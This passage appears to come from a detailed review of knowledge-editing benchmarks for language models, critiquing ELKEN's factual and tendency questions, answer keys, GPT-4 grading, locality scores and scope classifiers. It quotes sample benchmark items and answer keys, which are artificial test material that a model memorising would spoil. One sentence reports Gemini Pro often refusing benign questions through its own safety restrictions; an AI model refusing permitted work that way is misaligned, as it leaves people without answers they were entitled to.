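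The questions came from another set of handwritten templates, one for each relation. Each template turns the subject and relation into a question whose answer is the new object. Details such as the club's league came from Wikidata. Finally, GPT-3.5 rewrote each event as a news item of one to five sentences, with instructions to keep all the names, places and dates. The researchers checked every rewritten event and found few errors.

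ELKEN contains 841 event edits, with 3,142 in-scope questions (fewer than four per event on average) and 3,307 out-of-scope questions. (The paper's text swaps the two question totals, but its table and its later analysis of the test questions support 3,142 as the in-scope total.) Peng and colleagues put different event types in the training set (such as deaths and divorces) and the test set (such as marriages and transfers), so an editing method that trains on ELKEN cannot simply memorize what a transfer changes.

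### A transfer in six triples

The paper lists six affected triples for the transfer template. For Messi's move to Inter Milan, they work out as follows:

| Fact about the player | New value in the template | Messi at Inter Milan |
|---|---|---|
| Club | Club B | Inter Milan |
| League | Club B's league | Serie A |
| Coach | Club B's coach | Inter Milan's coach |
| City of residence | Club B's city | Milan |
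| Country of residence | Club B's country | Italy |
| Jersey number | Unknown | Unknown |

The event specifies only the club. To give the league, coach, city and country, the model has to use facts about Inter Milan. The jersey number can't be inferred from facts about the club. Messi wore 10 at Inter Miami and might wear it again in Milan, but the transfer removes the reason to believe that he does, so "unknown" is the right answer even if the old number later turns out to be correct.

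Some of these triples do not meet the annotators' standard of definite change. A player can live outside his club's city, or even in another country. If he moves between two clubs in the same league, his league stays the same, and a model that ignored the transfer would still answer the league question correctly. Peng and colleagues do not mention removing such cases. ReCoE, the benchmark in *Propagation and Pitfalls*, gives no credit for them because it counts only answers that change.

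The template for election wins has a similar problem. According to its list, the winner becomes head of state, lives and works in the capital, and has an office in the official residence, while the previous head of state's office becomes unknown. In many countries, though, the winner takes over weeks or months after the vote. If a sitting president wins again, almost nothing on the list changes. A template fixes the consequences before the names are filled in, so exceptions like these are hard to avoid without checking each finished event.

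### Where the models go wrong

Peng and colleagues used the factual questions for two further analyses. Both use in-context editing, so the model only has to recognize what the event changes, without storing the edit or searching for it. One analysis compares questions whose answers become unknown with questions that have a definite answer. The other compares questions that need background knowledge with questions that don't, and checks whether the model can recall that knowledge when asked directly. All figures are percentages.

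| Model | Answer becomes unknown | Answer is definite | Background needed | No background needed | Background recalled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 28.2 | 63.9 | 44.0 | 55.6 | 43.5 |
| TULU 2 | 44.2 | 76.5 | 59.9 | 65.9 | 73.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 50.1 | 73.8 | 49.8 | 69.1 | 61.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | 67.8 | 60.0 | 23.3 | 76.0 | 82.2 |
| GPT-4 | 63.6 | 79.9 | 62.0 | 79.5 | 95.7 |
| Gemini Pro | 54.0 | 73.2 | 52.7 | 70.5 | 84.5 |

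Of the 2,171 in-scope test questions, 797 have answers that become unknown. GPT-4 answered 63.6% of these correctly, compared with 79.9% of those with a definite answer. This suggests that models often fail to carry an edit through when they have to give up an old answer and have no new one to replace it. For example, if Messi moves to a Serie A club, the model can replace his old league with Serie A, but it has no new shirt number to replace his old one.

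However, the scores do not show why an answer was wrong. A model that outputs 10 as Messi's new number may have failed to account for the transfer's effect on his number, or it may have predicted that he would get the same one.

The prompt also tells the model to reply "unknown" if it doesn't know the answer. This favors models that readily say "unknown", since always saying it would get 37% of the in-scope test questions right. GPT-3.5 may have said it too often. It was the only model to do better on unknown answers than on definite ones, and it scored only 23.3% on questions that needed background knowledge, even though it could recall 82.2% of that knowledge. GPT-J, by contrast, got only 28.2% of the unknown answers right. Peng and colleagues infer that training models to follow instructions, which GPT-J had not received, helps them delete knowledge. A simpler explanation may be that a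 model without this training ignores the instruction to reply "unknown".

The annotators marked 393 questions that need a fact the event doesn't contain, such as the league Inter Milan plays in. GPT-4 could recall 95.7% of these facts but answered only 62.0% of the questions correctly. Even if every fact it couldn't recall led to a wrong answer, it knew the fact and still answered wrongly on at least 33.7% of the questions, so most of its errors came from failing to use what it knew. GPT-J could recall 43.5% of the facts and answered 44.0% of the questions correctly, so missing knowledge could explain nearly all of its errors.

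Peng and colleagues conclude that the models fail at multi-step reasoning. But the prompt told the models to output only a noun, so they could not first write out that Messi plays for Inter Milan and that Inter Milan plays in Serie A. The result is good evidence that the late 2023 version of GPT-4 often failed to combine two facts without writing out the steps. A model that reasons at length before answering, as newer ones usually do, might well close much of the gap.

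Some of the errors may also come from the labels. ELKEN scores factual answers by exact match, so a correct answer in different words can count as wrong. When the question is which city Messi now lives in, "unknown" is a cautious answer, since the news item says only that he changed clubs.

### Consequences from logical rules

Every new event type in ELKEN needs its own handwritten list. In *Benchmarking Knowledge Editing using Logical Rules*, Moteu Ngoli, Kouagou and colleagues (2026) try to find the consequences with software instead. They start from questions in two existing benchmarks, the multilingual MLaKE and the part of MQuAKE based on real changes. A program picks out the entities in each question and downloads triples about them from DBpedia, a public database similar to Wikidata. Another program, AMIE3, searches the triples for patterns and expresses them as rules. A language model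 then uses the relevant rules and triples to write a question that should take several steps of reasoning.

Their leading example is the actress Valerie Hobson. An edit changes her citizenship from the United Kingdom to Australia, and the rule is

$$\text{spouse}(X, Y) \wedge \text{citizenship}(X, Z) \Rightarrow \text{nationality}(Y, Z)$$

Spouses usually share a citizenship, but one does not automatically gain a new citizenship when the other does. Under this rule, however, Hobson's husband must now be Australian too, so a model that keeps him British is marked wrong despite reasoning correctly. The answer key contains the same mistake as moving Messi's birthplace to the Netherlands because he became a Dutch citizen.

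The published sample questions have more basic faults. They come from an original question about where the astronomer Carl Sagan worked. One asks for his occupation, using a rule about entries that share a thumbnail image, and the expected answer is "author", which changing his workplace would not affect. Another asks which college he studied at, and the expected answer is Cornell, where he taught, but he studied at the University of Chicago. In the published procedure, the language model that writes the questions gets the rules and the original triples but not the edit, so it cannot make sure its questions depend on the edit.

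Moteu Ngoli and colleagues tested three editing methods on versions of GPT-2. They scored answers from 0 to 100 by how many words they shared with the expected answer. With finetuning on MLaKE, GPT-2 Large scored 24.58 on the edited facts and 0.45 on the rule-based questions, which the researchers interpret as a failure to propagate the edits. With a method called Knowledge Neurons, GPT-2 XL showed the reverse pattern, scoring 1.34 on the edited facts and 14.26 on their supposed consequences. The researchers see this as a sign that the method generalizes well, but the model more probably answered from what it already knew, because a model that has barely taken in an edit has little from which to derive consequences.

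Automatic rules could still work if they were stricter. Siblinghood is symmetric by definition, so a program can safely apply that rule to any edit about siblings. The program could then compute the answer from the edited triples and discard the question if the answer had not changed. The rule about spouses would fit better in a question about what an edit makes likely, where a British husband would be an exception rather than a contradiction.

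## Questions about tendencies the event makes likely

A database can supply Messi's new league once his new club is known, but no database holds next season's ticket revenue. Peng and colleagues therefore had GPT-3.5 write both the tendency questions and their answers, and hired people to check the ones used for testing. The tendency part of ELKEN is the larger one and contains 7,857 in-scope questions.

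### Inventing the events

The tendency half reuses the 841 events from the factual half. Most of these, such as marriages and transfers, have few effects beyond the people and organizations involved. To get events with broader effects, Peng and colleagues chose 18 topics, including energy, law, agriculture, health, fashion and sports. GPT-3.5 wrote ten batches of ten events for each topic, for a total of 1,800.

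GPT-3.5 had to write one-sentence events that would probably change something for their subject. The prompt's main example was Cristiano Ronaldo moving from his Saudi club to Manchester City, after which the Saudi club's influence might decline and City's might rise. Each event had to name a specific subject, not just "a company", and must not have actually happened. GPT-3.5 also had to leave out the event's effects, including phrases such as "leading to". Otherwise, a model could find the answer to a tendency question in the event description, as it can with some of *EVEDIT*'s questions.

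The researchers then removed near-duplicates by dropping one event from any pair that scored above 0.4 on ROUGE-1, a measure of how many words two texts share. This left only 674 new events, less than 40% of the number requested. GPT-3.5 probably repeated itself a good deal, but the filter is also crude when events are only a sentence long. It would treat "Nigeria signs a trade agreement with Brazil" and "Nigeria signs a defense agreement with Brazil" as duplicates because they differ by one word, though their consequences are quite different.

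As in the factual half, the training and test sets cover different kinds of events. For example, energy and law are training topics, while health and sports are test topics.

### Six questions for each event

GPT-3.5 wrote six in-scope questions for each event, along with two out-of-scope questions whose answer is always "no significant change". It had to follow these rules for the in-scope questions:

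- Each question has three options, such as "improved", "declined" and "had no significant effect".
- The question doesn't mention the event.
- It makes sense on its own, with full names in place of phrases like "the region" or "the person".
- It uses tentative words such as "may" and "tends to" where possible.
- Two of the six questions are about something other than the event's subject.

The second rule prevents a question from revealing the edited fact. "How will Messi's move to Inter Milan affect the club's ticket revenue?" would tell the model about the transfer even if the edit had failed. The last rule tests how far the effects of an edit spread. In Messi's case, a question might be about the club he left or a rival club in Milan.

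To show GPT-3.5 what they wanted, Peng and colleagues included a worked example in the prompt. The event is a new Middle East peace deal that ends a long conflict, and these are its six questions in shortened form:

| Question about | Options | Expected answer |
|---|---|---|
| Stability of the Middle East | Continue to improve; deteriorate anew; no significant effect | Continue to improve |
| Political relations among countries in the region | Continue to be strained; strengthened; no significant effect | Strengthened |
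| Economic prospects of Middle Eastern countries | Booming; plunging into instability; no significant impact | Booming |
| Frequency of terrorist activities in the region | Persisting; decreasing; no significant effect | Decreasing (implied) |
| Threat of international terrorism | Decrease; increase; remain the same | Decrease |
| Global oil market | Increase in supply; decrease in supply; no noticeable change | Increase in supply |

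None of the questions mentions the deal, and the last two go beyond the Middle East, as the rules require. But two of the others break the rules by using the phrase "the region".

The answer options cause more problems. If the deal changes nothing, terrorist activity persists, so "persisting" and "no significant effect" are both correct. The options for political relations overlap in the same way. On the economy, someone who expects modest growth has to choose between "booming" and "no significant impact", and neither fits.

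The oil question needs the most guesswork. Peace could reopen oil fields or shipping routes that the fighting had closed. But producers might then cut output to keep prices up, and if the conflict was far from any oil, supply might hardly change. The event doesn't name the countries that signed the deal, so it's unclear which outcome is most likely.

This example served only to guide GPT-3.5, and the people who later checked the test questions were told to reject ambiguous ones. Still, GPT-3.5 was imitating a flawed example.

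### How people checked the answers

Peng and colleagues first checked a sample of 100 questions and found that about 85% had correct answers, which they treat as a sign of high quality. The training questions were not checked again, so perhaps one in seven of them has a wrong answer.

Annotators from a commercial company, who had to pass a qualifying exam, checked the test questions. For each question, an annotator saw the event and GPT-3.5's proposed answer, then marked the answer "correct", "incorrect" or "unsure". "Unsure" also covered ambiguous questions, near-repeats and impossible events. Annotators could use a search engine but not a language model. Each question received two annotations, and the researchers dropped it if the annotations differed or the answer was marked incorrect.

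The final agreement between annotators was 95.6%, well above what chance would produce. Because most of the proposed answers were right, chance agreement would be high: two people who each marked a random 85% of the answers as correct would agree about 75% of the time. However, confirming an answer already on the page is easier than coming up with it independently, so the figure probably overstates how often two people would make the same prediction.

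If all 844 test events started with six in-scope questions, the checking removed about 22% of them, leaving 3,968 of 5,064. It cost about $1,000 in total, or roughly seven cents a judgment with eight questions per event and two annotations of each. At that rate, annotators probably didn't spend long researching topics such as the oil market.

The annotators also needed a standard for what makes a prediction correct. Their instructions set it at a probability of more than 50%. If *t* is the proposed tendency and *e* is the event, the answer is correct when

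$$P(t \mid e) > 0.5$$

This rule prevents a question from having two right answers if its three options exclude one another, because at most one of them can have a probability above 50%. But if a rise in ticket revenue has a probability of 45%, no change 35% and a fall 20%, none of the options passes and the question should be dropped.

But the rule depends on how likely the outcome is after the event, not on whether the event made it more likely. Suppose Inter Milan had a 20% chance of higher ticket revenue before signing Messi and a 40% chance afterward. "Rise" fails the test, even though the transfer doubled the chance of a rise. If a club's chance of higher revenue instead falls from 80% to 60% when it sells its best player, "rise" passes, although the sale made a rise less likely.

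### Two ways to answer

ELKEN puts the same tendency questions to a model in two formats. In the multiple-choice format, the prompt lists the three options and the model may output only a letter, which must match the answer key exactly. In the open-ended format, the prompt omits the options and the model writes a free-form answer.

GPT-4 grades the open-ended answers. It receives the event, the question, the model's answer and the correct option from the multiple-choice version. It then gives whole-number scores from 1 to 5 for correctness (whether the predicted tendency matches the correct option), coherence (whether the reasons make sense and fit together) and comprehensiveness (whether the answer covers several aspects of the question). It also gives an overall score, which can't exceed 3 if correctness is 3 or lower. Peng and colleagues report the share of answers that receive a 5.

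The same models get quite different results in the two formats. These results are for in-context editing. All figures are percentages, and the last three columns show the share of answers with full marks.

| Model | Multiple choice | Correctness | Coherence | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 49.6 | 41.5 | 11.8 | 4.7 |
| TULU 2 | 75.9 | 55.4 | 40.7 | 14.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 88.0 | 62.3 | 58.9 | 26.2 |
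| GPT-3.5 | 91.6 | 69.8 | 67.4 | 22.7 |
| GPT-4 | 89.3 | 71.7 | 82.1 | 76.8 |
| Gemini Pro | 75.2 | 38.9 | 42.1 | 38.8 |

GPT-3.5 scored 2.3 points higher than GPT-4 on multiple choice, although GPT-4 scored about ten points higher on the factual questions. GPT-3.5 may have had an advantage on multiple choice because it wrote the answer key. The annotators could reject its answers, but the published procedure gave them no way to substitute better ones, so every answer in the key came from GPT-3.5. The gap is small, though, and there are other possible explanations. For example, GPT-4 may have chosen "no significant effect" more often.

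All the models scored lower on correctness in the open-ended format than on multiple choice. Most of the gap seems to come from strict scoring. Peng and colleagues found that if a score of 4 also counts as correct, the two formats usually agree to within ten points. A model that writes freely can also hedge, which it can't do when it has to pick a letter. Gemini Pro is a special case because it often triggered its own safety restrictions and gave no answer.

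The comprehensiveness scores are harder to interpret. The prompt for open-ended answers contains only an instruction to assume the event has happened and to answer from the event and the model's own knowledge, with no request for reasons, let alone several. A model that replied "ticket revenue will probably rise, because more people will want to see Messi" would have made the right inference from the edit, but could still lose marks for brevity. Correctness is the most important score for judging whether an edit has spread, followed by coherence, which matters considerably less.

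### Checking the judge

Since GPT-4's grades decide the open-ended results, Peng and colleagues compared some of them with a person's. One of the paper's authors gave an overall score to each of 120 sampled answers, half from Mistral 7B and half from GPT-4. The Spearman correlation between the two sets of scores, which measures how similarly two graders rank the same answers, was 74.4%, where 100% means identical rankings. Kendall's tau, a stricter measure of the same thing, was 69.8%. GPT-4 also gave higher scores on average, 4.34 compared with the human's 4.15.

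The researchers conclude that the judge is good enough for a cheap automatic method. The ranking results support this, at least for comparing models whose scores are far apart. The difference in averages is more of a problem, because the benchmark reports only the share of answers with a 5. If the whole difference of 0.19 came from answers that GPT-4 gave a 5 and the human gave a 4, the judge's share of 5s would be 19 percentage points too high. The true error could be smaller, but the averages alone don't rule out an error that large.

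Using a single human rater also makes the correlation hard to judge. Two people grading the same answers would disagree on some of them, and without knowing how often, one can't tell whether 74.4% is close to the best possible result. The judge was also the same version of GPT-4 that the benchmark tested, so it might have given higher scores to answers written in its own style. The paper doesn't give separate averages for Mistral's answers and GPT-4's, which would be useful because GPT-4's comprehensiveness score is almost twice that of any other model.

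### Whether a tendency has a right answer

A good judge is of little use if a question has no right answer. He and colleagues raised this objection when they dropped ELKEN's tendency questions, writing that trends are "influenced by factors beyond the current edited event". *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) also leaves them out, giving the same reason in the same words. It isn't independent support, because its five authors include all four from the first paper. Neither paper develops the objection beyond that one sentence, although dropping the questions removes about 60% of the benchmark.

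The objection that other factors might reverse a trend isn't very strong by itself. ELKEN's annotators judged what was probable, and such a judgment can be reasonable even if the outcome doesn't happen, as with a forecast of rain on a day that stays dry.

A stronger version of the objection is that the right prediction depends on what else the model believes. Suppose a model accepts that Messi has joined Inter Milan but also believes that the club's stadium is about to close for repairs. It might sensibly predict lower ticket revenue. ELKEN would mark that answer wrong, even though the model had accepted the edit and reasoned from it. Hase and colleagues similarly argued, about edits in general, that a surprising answer may reflect an unusual prior belief.

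Factual questions also depend on a model's other beliefs. A model that didn't know which league Inter Milan plays in would get Messi's new league wrong. But the tester can ask about that fact separately, as Peng and colleagues did, whereas nobody can list everything a model might consider relevant to ticket revenue.

If a tendency question asks only which way the event pushes, other things being equal, the stadium repairs don't matter, because they would happen with or without Messi. The tendency *t* is then the right answer if the event makes it more likely than it would otherwise have been:

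$$P(t \mid e) > P(t \mid \neg e)$$

This would answer the objection, but ELKEN's instructions don't consistently support it. ELKEN asked GPT-3.5 to write questions about the "possible tendency effects" of each event, and many of the options refer to a "significant effect". Both phrases suggest that the questions are about the direction of the effect. But the annotators judged whether an outcome was more than 50% likely, using their own knowledge and common sense. ELKEN told the tested models to answer from the event "and your knowledge", which encourages them to consider the stadium repairs. The only instruction to ignore other factors is in the prompt for writing out-of-scope questions, which the tested models never saw.

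The question writer, the annotators and the tested models had somewhat different tasks, but the difference may affect only a minority of questions. A question was kept only if its answer was both an effect that GPT-3.5 expected from the event and an outcome that two annotators thought probable. Where the two readings gave different answers, there was a fair chance that the annotators would reject the question. A question could still pass when a trend was already under way before the event.

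Holding everything else equal also requires a clear alternative to the event. In another of ELKEN's examples, Nikki Haley defeats Joe Biden in a US presidential election, and the expected prediction is a tougher immigration policy. That makes sense if the alternative is that Biden stays in office. A person who had expected Donald Trump to win might think Haley's victory made a tough policy less likely. The event description names the opponent she beat, which helps identify the alternative, but an event such as the Middle East peace deal has no similar clue. The conflict might otherwise have continued at the same level, spread, or died down without a deal.

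A tester could ask for the probability that Inter Milan's ticket revenue will rise, both before and after the edit, and score whether it moved in the right direction. This measures the edit's effect without mentioning the transfer. Writing the missing condition into the question ("Compared with what would have happened without the transfer, will Inter Milan's ticket revenue be higher, lower or about the same?") would tell the model about the transfer, which is against the question-writing rules. Comparing the two probabilities also allows for a model's unusual beliefs about the stadium, provided the edit doesn't change them.

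The objection is therefore a good reason to rewrite or rescore these questions, but a weaker reason to drop them altogether.

### Grading the reasoning instead of the answer

Another way around the dispute is to have no answer key for the outcome. Zheng and colleagues still ask causal questions about their invented future events, but Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of What If*, grade how a model gets from a premise to its consequences. Their benchmark, WhatIfBench, has 220 open questions, such as what would have happened if smartphones had never been widely adopted. One good answer might describe slower growth of the mobile internet, and another the portable devices people would have used instead. The researchers accept different answers as long as each one sticks to the premise and explains how one change leads to the next.

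The questions come from public sources, including the *xkcd What If* site, Quora and forums about alternate history and fictional worlds. Wang and colleagues kept 36% of 611 candidates, many after revision. About half of the final questions concern science and technology, about a third concern history and society, and the rest combine the two.

The scoring has two parts. First, GPT-5.4 breaks an answer into separate claims and draws a graph of the relations between them. Some relations are causal, such as a condition or a result, while others only mark a contrast or add detail. GPT-5.4 then checks each causal link. A link passes if the answer clearly states both claims and the dependence between them, in the right direction. The process score is the share of links that pass:

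$$\text{process score} = \frac{\text{causal links that the answer supports}}{\text{all causal links in the graph}}$$

For the second part, each question has its own list of requirements, such as staying faithful to the premise, covering the main mechanisms and acknowledging uncertainty. GPT-5.4 scores the answer from 1 to 10 on each of the *n* requirements. If $S_j$ is the score on requirement *j*, then

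$$\text{rubric score} = \frac{1}{10n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} S_j$$

The final score is the average of the two, expressed as a percentage. GPT-5.5 scored highest of the six models tested, at 64.62, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 at 59.11. All six had higher process scores on science and technology than on history and society. GPT-5.5, for example, scored 72.77 on science and technology and 57.38 on history and society.

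Wang and colleagues also examined the faults in answers with a final score below 60. The most common fault in every model was a causal gap, where the answer jumps to a consequence without adequately explaining the steps in between. Premise drift, where the answer departs from the premise it was meant to assume, is closer to a failed edit. It occurred in 14.5% of GPT-5.5's weak answers and in 30 to 39% of those from the other models. A multiple-choice question can't detect either fault if the model still picks the right option.

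The check on the judge was more informative than ELKEN's because it also measured how well people agreed with one another. For the final score, the Spearman correlation was 0.815 between the judge and the human raters and 0.903 between humans, so the judge was fairly close to human agreement. It was less close on the rubric score, where the correlations were 0.726 and 0.888. Human auditors judged 89 to 92% of the extracted links in the graphs to be valid, so a model may lose some points for mistakes in the graph.

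This method doesn't require choosing one correct future, but it lacks a check that ELKEN has. The process score depends on whether an answer states its causal links clearly, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't establish whether the links are true. If a model writes that Messi's arrival will anger Inter Milan's fans, who will then boycott matches, causing ticket revenue to fall, the answer could get a perfect process score because every link is explicit. ELKEN's answer key would reveal the mistake, while the rubric might reveal it only if it included a relevant requirement.

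The answer "revenue will rise" reveals very little about how the model reached it. The answer may come from the transfer, because more people will pay to see Messi, or just from an assumption that revenue at big clubs usually grows. An explanation can help separate these cases, although a model's stated reasons are not always the ones that produced its answer. WhatIfBench involves no edits beyond the premise in each question, but a tester could ask an edited model which way revenue will move and why, then check both the direction and whether the explanation starts from the transfer.

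## Questions whose answers should not change

A model can also apply an edit too broadly. After it is edited to place Messi at Inter Milan, it might give Milan as his birthplace or answer that his old teammates play in Serie A too. It could make these mistakes and still answer every question about the transfer correctly, so its reliability score would not reveal them. Out-of-scope questions are meant to detect such mistakes.

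### Unaffected facts about the same people

For the factual half of ELKEN, Peng and colleagues wrote questions about an event's own subjects, using relations the event doesn't affect. They listed the relations that each type of event affects and treated the rest of their 81 relations as unaffected. For each event, they sampled five unaffected triples and took the answers from Wikidata. After Messi's transfer, for example, a question might be about his birthplace or his mother. The edit and the question both name Messi, so a system that reacts to the name alone will wrongly apply the edit.

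A public dataset called *Rethinking Benchmarking model editing* appears to reproduce ELKEN's test events. In one of them, the actor Adam Sandler starts a degree at the University of Oslo. The out-of-scope questions ask for his native language, wife, citizenship, father and birthplace. A model that inferred Norwegian citizenship from his studying in Norway would get the citizenship question wrong. A similarly loose inference changed Messi's birthplace to the Netherlands in *EVEDIT*'s example.

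Some events have fewer than five such questions. Alex Ferguson's move to AFC Bournemouth has only one, about his gender. The benchmark averages just under four per event, probably because Wikidata lacks many of the facts. Some of the questions are also very easy. Of the first 30 events in the dataset, 20 include a question about someone's gender, which hardly any edit would affect. All the factual out-of-scope questions for these 30 events are about a person rather than the club, company or university involved. If an edit about Airbus dismissing its chief executive also made a model give the wrong location for the company's headquarters, these questions would not detect the error.

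### Unrelated trends

For the tendency half, GPT-3.5 had to write out-of-scope questions about a subject other than the event's. The correct answer is always the last option, C ("no significant change"). For example, the prompt's sample questions for the Middle East peace deal are about how Russia's average temperature and Canada's number of official languages might change.

These questions are easier because nothing connects them to the event. A model only has to detect that Canada's official languages are a different topic from a peace deal, without inferring what the deal does. A harder question would be closely related to the event. For example, Messi's transfer will probably raise Inter Milan's ticket revenue, but it won't change the number of seats in the stadium. Answering questions about both correctly requires knowledge of how a star signing affects a club.

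The answer key makes the task easier still. For the first 31 events in *Rethinking Benchmarking model editing*, these are the correct options for the tendency questions:

| Questions | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| In scope | 62 | 71 | 0 |
| Out of scope | 0 | 0 | 22 |

A model that always chose C would get every out-of-scope question right and have perfect locality, since its answers would never change. Its reliability on these events would be zero, though, so the strategy would be easy to detect. A model would be harder to detect if it chose C when a question seemed unrelated to the event and otherwise guessed between A and B. It would still get the out-of-scope questions right, along with about half of the in-scope ones, without predicting any event's effects. "No change" is never the right answer to an in-scope question, even in the few that list it under a letter other than C, so none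 of these questions requires a model to recognize that an event leaves something about its own subject unchanged.

Annotators seem to have found the out-of-scope questions harder to approve than the in-scope ones. If each of the 844 test events started with two out-of-scope questions, checking reduced the total from 1,688 to 940, a loss of about 44% and twice the rate for in-scope questions. The annotators' 50% standard may be part of the reason. For example, Russia's average temperature is more likely to rise than to stay the same, with or without a peace deal, so "no significant change" is correct only if the question is about the effect of the deal.

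Seven of the 22 questions in the table still break the rules, because they are about a person or organization that took part in the event. When Airbus dismisses its chief executive, the expected answer is that demand for Airbus aircraft does not change. When Sandler enrolls in Oslo, the expected answer is that his films' popularity in Norway does not change, although the news would surely get some attention there. In the worst example, the economist Amartya Sen marries the actress Helen Mirren, and the expected answer to how "this new development" might affect their personal lives is that it won't.

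### Stable answers and true answers

Locality compares a model's answers with its own earlier answers, not with an answer key, so errors in Wikidata don't affect the score. The dataset lists Sandler's father as Gabriel tzam Puebla, but his father was Stanley Sandler. A model that answers "Stanley Sandler" both times gets full credit, even though that answer doesn't match the key.

Measuring locality by whether answers stay the same penalizes a model for correcting itself. Suppose it first says that Sandler was born in Manchester, New Hampshire, where he grew up, and after the edit gives his real birthplace, Brooklyn. The new answer is right, but it counts against locality just as a change from Brooklyn to Oslo would. If a model has 80% locality, the other 20% of its answers could all be new mistakes or all be corrections. Reporting accuracy before and after the edit would help tell these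 apart, at least where the answer key is reliable.

A model's answer can change without a change in belief. ELKEN scores factual locality by exact match, and many of its relations have several correct answers. For example, the dataset lists Lionel Richie's occupation as "saxophonist". A model that called him a singer before the edit and a songwriter afterward would lose credit, though the two answers are compatible.

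An event in the prompt can also change what a tendency question seems to mean. Without an event, a well-informed model might say that Russia's average temperature will increase, since the climate is warming. If the prompt then describes a peace deal and tells the model to answer from the event and its own knowledge, the model may take the question to be about the deal's effect and choose "no significant change". That answer matches ELKEN's key, but the model loses credit because its answer changed. Peng and colleagues suggest that locality is low on ELKEN because events have such broad effects that models struggle to contain them. That may be true, but some of the lost credit could come from this shift in meaning. Comparing the edited answers with the key would show how much.

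For open-ended answers, GPT-4 rates how consistent the two versions are from 1 to 5. One worked example in its prompt concerns the popularity of Indian cuisine in restaurants abroad. One answer predicts a temporary decline because of a corruption scandal in India, and the other predicts continued growth. The example gives this pair a 3, even though it looks like a clear case of an event's effects spreading too far and the instructions reserve a score of 1 for completely inconsistent tendencies.

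A high locality score can also mean that the edit failed. After Peng and colleagues finetuned Mistral 7B on the event descriptions, the model scored 100.0% for locality on multiple-choice tendency questions but answered only 4.1% of the in-scope factual questions correctly. It had evidently learned very little about the events, so there was little that could affect its other answers.

### A classifier that decides when an edit applies

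In-context editing relies on the model to determine whether the event in its prompt is relevant to the question. SERAC uses a separate classifier for this. In ELKEN's version, one model answers every question, and it receives a stored edit only if the classifier predicts that the edit applies.

Peng and colleagues trained two small language models as classifiers, one for facts and one for tendencies. These are GPT-4's results with SERAC, in-context editing, and dense retrieval, which always adds the stored event that seems closest in meaning to the question. All figures are percentages, and the tendency questions are multiple choice.

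| Method | Facts: reliability | Facts: locality | Tendencies: reliability | Tendencies: locality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-context editing | 73.5 | 56.9 | 89.3 | 49.8 |
| Dense retrieval | 68.7 | 56.1 | 80.6 | 51.8 |
| SERAC | 31.4 | 80.6 | 81.4 | 92.3 |

On tendencies, SERAC's tradeoff looks excellent. Its reliability is about 8 points lower than that of in-context editing, but its locality is more than 42 points higher. It achieved this even though its tendency classifier was only 55% accurate, not much better than the 50% expected from random guessing. The classifier for facts was 69.1% accurate, yet SERAC's reliability on facts was less than half that of in-context editing.

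SERAC scored 37 points below dense retrieval on facts but slightly above it on tendencies, probably because a blocked edit does less harm to tendency questions. If the classifier wrongly blocks the news of Messi's transfer, GPT-4 lacks the information to answer that he plays in Serie A, but it can still guess that ticket revenue at a big Italian club will rise. A classifier can therefore make many mistakes on tendency questions without lowering reliability, as long as the unedited model would have given the expected answer.

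Blocking an edit also helps locality almost automatically. The model receives the original question with nothing added, so it should give the same answer as before.

Even so, the classifier can't easily account for all of GPT-4's 92.3%. The paper describes only one tendency classifier, which presumably served all six models. With SERAC, TULU 2 changed 41% of its out-of-scope answers. If blocked questions always get the same answer as before, the classifier must have let at least 41% of them through. GPT-4 changed about half of its answers when the event was always in the prompt. If it had also changed half of the answers that the classifier let through, its locality would have been about 79%. Peng and colleagues don't explain the difference. GPT-4 may have changed unusually few answers to those questions, so its high score is weak evidence that the classifier correctly identified which questions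 an event affects.

Scope is hard to judge for tendencies because the questions may not mention the event. A question about the global oil market and a question about Russia's temperature both share few words with a report of a peace deal. To identify only the oil question as in scope, a classifier needs the information that wars can interrupt oil supplies, which is much of what the model itself needs to answer that question.

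### Tests in which every edit applies

ELKEN includes questions where a system should ignore the edit. Singh (2026), in *On Scope Classification and Current Knowledge-Editing Benchmarks*, argues that some widely used tests lack such questions, so they cannot measure how well a system judges whether an edit applies.

Singh built INLAY, an editor that stores edits in a table and leaves the model's weights unchanged. For each question, INLAY can recite a stored answer, reason from retrieved text, or abstain, which means ignoring the edits and answering from the model's own knowledge. Singh tried every available action on 1,689 questions from CounterFact, MQuAKE and WikiUpdate. The edits were supplied as clean facts, ordinary prose, or facts extracted from prose.

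This made it possible to calculate the most that any scope classifier could gain. Let $s_i(a)$ equal 1 if action $a$ gives the right answer to question $i$, and 0 otherwise. A perfect classifier would always pick an action that works, if there is one. The comparison is with a fixed rule, which recites the stored answer where the format allows it and otherwise reasons from the retrieved text. The possible gain over *N* questions is

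$$\text{headroom} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\max_a s_i(a) - s_i(a_{\text{fixed}})\right]$$

The headroom was exactly zero for all nine combinations of dataset and format. Overall, the perfect classifier and the fixed rule both answered 78.74% of the questions correctly. Abstaining worked on only 19 questions, and another action also worked on each of those.

The correct answer to every question is the one that the edit introduced, so a model that ignores the edit will normally give the old answer and be marked wrong. A system that always applies the edit is never penalized for doing so.

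Before finding this, Singh had trained a component to judge when retrieved edits were reliable, and it raised accuracy by 15.9 points on two of the MQuAKE sets. The component was mostly turning off earlier filters that had wrongly blocked edits, although it had seemed to be making good decisions about individual questions. The fixed rule did just as well with no training. A higher score after adding a classifier therefore doesn't show that the classifier can judge scope.

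Singh removed the relevant edit from the table for a random half of the questions, to create cases in which abstaining was right. The headroom rose to 4.2 percentage points, and abstaining was the only action that worked on 52 questions. Nearly all of the gain came from questions whose edit was missing, where the headroom was 7.85 points, compared with 0.25 points for the rest. This supports Singh's explanation of the original result. As Singh acknowledges, though, deleting an edit is an artificial way to make an out-of-scope question. It tests whether a system will reject the other edits in its table, but not whether it will keep Messi's birthplace the same when given an edit about his transfer.

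CounterFact includes questions about neighboring subjects whose answers should stay the same, so Singh's conclusion that these benchmarks cannot measure scope at all is too broad. The appendix to Singh's paper includes scores on these questions. With GPT-J, INLAY scored 82.6%, while WISE, another editor that has to decide when to use its edits, scored 99.9%, although in a run with fewer edits. The zero headroom applies to questions about the edited facts themselves. Singh also recognizes RippleEdits as a partial exception because it includes questions on other facts about the same subject.

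### Negated and true-or-false questions

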